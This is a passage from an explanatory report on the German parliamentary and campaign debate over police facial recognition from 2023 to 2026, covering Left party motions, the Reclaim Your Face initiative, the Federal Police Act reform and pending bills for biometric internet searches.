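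The motion does not discuss Germany's state police forces, which work largely under state law. A federal statute could bind the Federal Police and the BKA and regulate criminal investigations. It is less clear whether such a statute could stop a state from using facial recognition to avert danger, as Hesse now does.

The members argued that a ban would carry out what the governing Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and FDP had promised in their coalition agreement, which rejected biometric recording for surveillance purposes. They also noted that members of all three parties had publicly supported stricter national rules.

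### The Left's 2023 motion

The Left had already called for a ban nine months earlier, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, 2023) set out eleven aims for the German government in the negotiations, including a ban without exceptions on biometric identification and categorisation in public, and on emotion recognition. Categorisation means sorting people by a trait such as sex or ethnicity without necessarily identifying them. The European Parliament had just backed a full ban on live biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*, but the final Act did not adopt it.

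The digital affairs committee debated the motion on 8 November 2023. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records Petra Sitte as The Left's only speaker and no remarks by Domscheit-Berg. Sitte said that the government was allowing facial recognition through the back door by accepting retrospective searches, contrary to the coalition agreement. Anna Christmann of the economy ministry replied that the government still wanted EU law to rule out live identification. She said its view on retrospective identification was more nuanced and not yet settled, and referred to the need to analyse evidence.

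Ronja Kemmer of the conservative CDU/CSU objected to treating all emotion recognition the same way and mentioned a promising project with autistic children. The 2024 motion limited the ban on emotion recognition to public places, which the 2023 demand had not done. This change would avoid most of Kemmer's objection, though there is no evidence that the members made it for this reason. They also dropped categorisation from the proposed ban, and The Left restored it in 2026.

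Tabea Rößner of the Greens largely agreed with The Left about facial recognition in public, but she rejected the motion because it would have classed all foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Every parliamentary group except The Left voted against it in the digital affairs and legal affairs committees, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). Because the motion bundled so many demands, the vote is a poor measure of support for a biometric ban. The 2024 motion left out most of the other issues.

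### Reclaim Your Face

The 2024 motion links to Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign by civil liberties groups against biometric mass surveillance. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* lists roughly 47,000 euros in funding, about 45,000 of it from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The CCC, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage led the campaign in Germany.

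FIfF, which had criticised the Südkreuz trial, also joined. Its *Europäische Bürgerinitiative für eine Zukunft ohne biometrische Massenüberwachung* (2021) presents the campaign as a continuation of earlier German protests. In early 2020, FIfF had helped oppose an Interior Ministry plan for facial recognition at 149 stations and airports, which the ministry then shelved.

The campaign's main tool was a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition for a new EU law. An initiative needs one million signatures within a year, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. If it succeeds, the European Commission must meet the organisers and respond officially, but need not propose a law. The Commission registered the initiative in January 2021, and the organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February. Because of the pandemic, the Commission extended the deadline to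 1 August 2022.

By then the organisers had almost 80,000 signatures, less than 8 percent of what they needed. Almost 30,000 came from Germany, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). The organisers had refused to use targeted advertising on social media and noted that all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used it.

They nevertheless counted the campaign as a political success, pointing to the German coalition agreement of November 2021 and a European Parliament resolution against biometric mass surveillance a month earlier. Both came while the campaign was running, but the timing alone does not show how much the campaign contributed. Data protection authorities were also calling for a ban then.

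The initiative asked the Commission to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. On its own, this wording could allow a targeted search for one suspect. An annex goes further and calls for an explicit ban on biometric identification and profiling in public places, including online, on the grounds that such practices are inherently disproportionate. Domscheit-Berg's motion is close to the annex, but it seeks a German law and only a moratorium at EU level, whereas the campaign wanted a permanent EU ban. Both texts mention gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice in the same order. The initiative took this list from the European Data Protection Supervisor, so the overlap does not show that the members copied it from the campaign.

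Domscheit-Berg's only documented support for the campaign is that one link, which the motion cites as an example of organisations warning about the technology. The campaign's list of political supporters includes the SPD's youth wing, the German and Czech Pirate parties and four members of the European Parliament, but not her. She left the Pirates in 2014, so their support cannot count as hers. She may have signed the initiative as a private citizen, but a search found no evidence of this or of any role in the campaign.

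### The open letter of 13 March 2024

Several of the German groups behind Reclaim Your Face also wrote to members of the Bundestag on the day the European Parliament passed the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024) has 17 signatories, including Amnesty International, the CCC, the Catholic charity Caritas and an umbrella group that supports football fans in legal trouble. They asked for a national ban on every form of remote biometric identification. The letter does not mention emotion recognition or an EU moratorium.

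The signatories gave much the same reasons as Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, citing wide exceptions, the loss of anonymity and the coalition's promises. But they were more careful about the coalition agreement, which had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public through EU law. They argued that a national ban had become the right means because the EU negotiations had not fully achieved this. They also put more weight on possible abuse by a future government, and on members of marginalised groups who may avoid protests for fear of reprisals.

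The Left tabled its motion within a week of the letter. The letter may have influenced the timing, although the motion does not cite it. The demand predates the letter, since Domscheit-Berg had already signed the party's call for a ban without exceptions in June 2023.

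## How the Bundestag and the police authorities answered the call for a ban

Domscheit-Berg's demand had precedents in other parties. In January 2020, while the Interior Ministry was considering facial recognition at stations and airports, the FDP and the Greens, both then in opposition, each tabled a motion against automated facial recognition in public. At the end of 2021 they formed a government with the SPD, and the three parties promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public places. Less than three years later, the same coalition proposed letting the police use facial recognition to search the internet.

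No record of a debate or vote on her own motion has turned up. If the Bundestag never decided on it, the motion lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in March 2025, because unfinished business does not carry over to the next term.

### The Klette search

Three weeks before the motion, police in Berlin arrested Daniela Klette, an alleged former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group. She had been in hiding for more than thirty years. Journalists working on a podcast had already run old pictures of her through PimEyes, a public search engine that finds web pages with faces similar to the one in a photograph. The search led them to pictures of a woman in a Berlin capoeira group.

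This was awkward for the police, and it remains the most persuasive example on their side. Anyone with a browser could run a search that investigators had no clear legal basis to run. The BKA's own facial recognition system searches only pictures that the authorities already hold, so it can't show where a known fugitive has been living under another name.

The police said after the arrest that a tip from the public had led them to Klette. The case therefore shows only that a face search could have found her. It does not show how often such searches fail, since journalists rarely report their unsuccessful ones. It also supports retrospective searches of the internet much more than live facial recognition by cameras in stations.

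False matches are a bigger problem on the internet than in a station because the collection of faces is much larger. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search for one fugitive among a billion pictures would return about 1,000 pictures of other people. An investigator can start with the most similar faces and check them against age, scars or known habits, which makes the search useful despite the errors. But everyone on the list becomes a candidate in a criminal investigation only because they resemble the fugitive.

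### The 2024 security package

The coalition presented its security package in 2024 after several terrorist attacks. One of its bills, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, would have let the BKA compare biometric data retrospectively with publicly accessible data from the internet. All prosecuting authorities were to receive a similar power, covering photographs and voices of suspects and other wanted people. According to a Bundestag committee report's summary, the argument for the bill was that the police needed up-to-date tools against international terrorism and a secure legal footing for such comparisons.

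The second point deserves some weight, because a statute can at least set conditions if investigators are tempted to use public search engines anyway. The version that the Bundestag sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, required the BKA to log each search, including the software, the time and an identifier for the officer, and to inform the data protection supervisor afterwards. Any contractor processing data for the search had to be based in the EU or an associated Schengen state, which would have excluded the American company Clearview AI. These rules make misuse easier to detect, but they do not help the people whose pictures the software compares.

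The journalist Köver (2026) writes in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, an article for the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, that the package failed in the Bundesrat, but only the terrorism bill did. That bill contained the new police powers and needed the Bundesrat's consent. A second bill, which dealt with weapons and asylum among other things, became law.

After the first bill's defeat, another bill late in the same term, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse*, again included a biometric internet search for the BKA and added automated data analysis. Its opening formula, unlike the first bill's, did not mention the Bundesrat's consent, so the states could not have stopped it simply by withholding approval. It did not become law before the term ended.

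Domscheit-Berg has made no known statement on the package's face searches, and her motion only partly indicates her view. Its objection to retrospective searches would apply, since police can identify demonstrators from a photograph on a news site just as they can from police footage. But she and her colleagues demanded a ban "in public places" and did not say whether that includes the internet.

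### The Left's new attempt in March 2026

The Left closed this gap a year after Domscheit-Berg left parliament. In its motion of 17 March 2026, led by Donata Vogtschmidt, the party treats the automated search of internet data as a form of remote identification and asks the government to examine how to stop the sale and use of PimEyes, Clearview AI and three similar tools. The rest of the motion reuses much of Domscheit-Berg's text, including an article number, outdated by 2026, for the AI Act's exception for suspects.

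The party added arguments that she had not made. The Deutscher Bundestag text cites Südkreuz as evidence that false alarms can outweigh investigative successes even at low error rates, and argues that software recognises women and people with dark skin less reliably. It also warns that context can lead to discrimination, for example if pictures place an asylum seeker in a particular part of town. The members pointed to the US immigration agency ICE, which they said was using Clearview AI and a mobile face-scanning app against protesters as well as migrants. This example supports their fear that a state will extend such tools to political opponents, but the EU's AI Act does not govern US agencies, so it is weaker evidence of what German police could lawfully do.

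Four committees considered the motion on 10 June 2026, and all recommended rejecting it. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) gives the positions taken in the lead committee, digital affairs.

| Party | Vote on the motion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Against | Thanked the government for its work on amending the AI Act |
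| SPD | Against | A bill already before parliament met the motion's central aims, and developments in the EU had made it obsolete |
| AfD | Abstained | The motion would block necessary security tools across the board |
| Greens | In favour | Deep intrusion, chilling effect, potential for discrimination and doubtful benefit for the police |
| The Left | In favour | The technology is error-prone and discriminatory |

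The two governing parties hardly engaged with the substance. The CDU/CSU's recorded remark contains no argument about facial recognition. The SPD did not say which aims the pending bill, apparently the German law implementing the AI Act, would meet. The Left had complained in March that the cabinet's version contained no limits on remote identification. The July amendment to the AI Act also did little to support the SPD's argument, because it did not extend the ban on biometric identification. The AfD made the clearest case against a ban, arguing that these tools could be useful in dangerous situations and prosecutions, but it abstained.

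The Greens' vote is a change from 2023, when they rejected The Left's broader motion on AI. This time the motion dealt only with biometrics. The Greens were also back in opposition, where a party can support a ban more easily than in a coalition that has to agree on police law. The FDP could not repeat its 2020 position because it no longer had seats in the Bundestag.

### Live recognition in Frankfurt and at federal stations

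By then, police in Hesse were already using live facial recognition, which the state had introduced around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. The Left described this as the first regular deployment in Germany. According to Schwarzbeck's (2026) netzpolitik.org commentary, *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, automated video surveillance of public space had previously existed only in Mannheim. The Mannheim system scans for suspicious behaviour and does not match faces with a watch list. In its motion, The Left also cited a press report that police in Saxony had admitted using facial recognition in 21 investigations, as well as the interior ministers' plans to consider it for football stadiums.

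The federal government followed with a reform of the Federal Police Act, most of which dated from 1994. The Bundestag's interior committee added live recognition to the bill through an amendment, according to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* on abgeordnetenwatch, a website that tracks how members vote. The committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) is dated 8 July. The chamber voted two days later, and taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the bill passed with the coalition's votes. A month before the vote, the SPD had told the digital affairs committee that The Left's main concerns were being met.

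The July vote turned out to be insufficient because the bill needed a majority of all members, at least 316 votes, and the presidium had only established a majority of those present. On 25 September the Bundestag repeated the vote without a debate, as Hausding (2026) reported on the parliament's website in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. This time 322 members voted in favour and 134 against, with 118 abstentions. The Greens, The Left and three AfD members opposed the bill. The Bundesrat approved the law the same day.

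Under the new law, the Federal Police may use live recognition at stations and other places within their jurisdiction in special situations of danger. Abgeordnetenwatch gives examples such as an urgent threat to life and the search for certain missing people, and says the police generally need a judge's order. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that supporters mentioned an abducted child during the debate.

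The abducted child is a good example for the police's case. The search is urgent, it concerns one person who would want to be found, and a judge can limit it to a few stations and a few hours. Objections about errors are weak when the watch list is this short, and approaching the wrong child does much less harm than missing the right one. Anyone who wants a ban without exceptions has to accept that it would forbid this search.

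Supporters of a ban can reply that the search still processes every passenger's face, and that the child is an argument for this exception but not for others that might be added later. The second reply assumes that more exceptions will follow, which the new law makes somewhat more plausible. The law also lets the Federal Police use AI to detect movements such as a raised fist, a drawn knife or someone falling onto the tracks. Such software does not identify anyone, but it gives the police a reason to connect station cameras to automated analysis all year round. Adding a watch list would then probably take little new equipment, leaving the legal conditions as the only obstacle.

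Domscheit-Berg had distrusted such conditions and wanted a German ban instead. The Bundestag used the freedom the AI Act gives member states and allowed the technology. Judging by the available descriptions, however, the law stays well short of permitting permanent scanning for everyone on a wanted list.

### Three bills for searching the internet

The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD revived internet face searches in spring 2026 and divided the new powers among three bills. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) concerns general police work and justifies the new powers by the continuing threat from terrorist organisations, including Islamic State, a threat that international conflicts can worsen. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* gives the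 BKA a biometric internet search against international terrorism, and the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* does the same for criminal investigations.

Dividing the package has a practical advantage for the government. The terrorism bill provides for the Bundesrat's consent, but the bill on criminal procedure does not. If the states again refused consent, the prosecutors who would use the power in a case like Klette's could still obtain it.

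The Left replied on 7 July with a second motion. Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen*, objected above all to wording that would allow a search where necessary to "clarify the facts" of a case. They feared that this would turn an exceptional measure into a standard police tool. The concern is reasonable, since almost any investigation aims to clarify facts, and much would depend on how strictly courts read "necessary". They demanded bans on identifying people in public by automated facial recognition and on databases that enable comprehensive biometric surveillance. Both bans would apply to companies as well as the state. The second addresses the source of the problem more directly than Domscheit-Berg's motion did, because an internet search for a face requires a large collection of faces.

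Two days later, on the day of the first reading, campaigners presented a petition against the package with more than 167,000 signatures (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). That is over five times the number of Germans who signed the Reclaim Your Face initiative. The comparison favours the newer campaign, because a European citizens' initiative requires more personal details than an ordinary online petition, and the 2026 petition opposed a whole package of powers. Still, a concrete government plan seems to have mobilised more people than the possibility of one.

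The interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September. Their views ranged from approval, in some cases with requests for changes, to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver reports that nearly all except the police representatives thought the bills needed changes. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills, saying they separate publicly accessible data from protected private communication and would let authorities retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions.

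His distinction is intuitive, but it works better for text than for faces. People who post an opinion online have chosen to publish it, while someone in the background of a stranger's holiday picture has made no such choice and may not know that the picture exists. WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers specialising in business crime, noted that public images can come from intimate situations and found no adequate rules for that material in the criminal procedure bill. It also criticised the lack of protection for people with a right to refuse testimony, such as clergy, defence lawyers and journalists.

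Markus Löffelmann, a professor at a federal college for public administration, rejected the government's main constitutional analogy, which relies on Constitutional Court rulings about video surveillance and number-plate scanning. He argued that these rulings do not apply to face searches on the internet, which affect data deserving greater protection. He also considered the bills' thresholds and procedural safeguards insufficient.

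The sharpest legal dispute is over where the police would get the facial images. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance footage. An expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch concluded in September 2025 that searching the internet for faces is not technically feasible without such a database. The Bundestag's research service largely agreed in January 2026, but it identified possible ways around the prohibition, which covers only faces, not voices or gait, and might not apply to a database that the police compile for a targeted investigation or without AI. The Act also does not apply to national security.

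At the hearing, Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, welcomed the bills' openness to different technologies because the police could use a provider such as PimEyes instead of collecting and storing the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. The Act's literal wording gives her some support, since an officer who submits a query does not build a database. Köver objected that the providers themselves violate the Act by collecting the pictures. If she is right, the police would pay for, or at least depend on, an activity that European authorities are supposed to stop. Using a provider would also give a private company the face of a suspect, who may be innocent.

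Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch told the committee that the planned duties to delete data would achieve little, because people would have to assume that their faces and voices were in the database anyway. Even if the police delete their search results after a case, they cannot make an outside provider delete the pictures it searched. The objection is weaker if the police compile a temporary database for one investigation and then destroy it, if that is feasible at all.

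News searches found no final vote on the three bills by early December 2026, so internet face searches by the police remained a proposal. Live recognition at federal stations, however, had cleared both chambers. The courts had not yet settled the matter at the state or federal level. A challenge to Hesse's police law was pending before the administrative court in Frankfurt, but because it concerns a state law, a ruling would not decide whether the new federal powers are constitutional.
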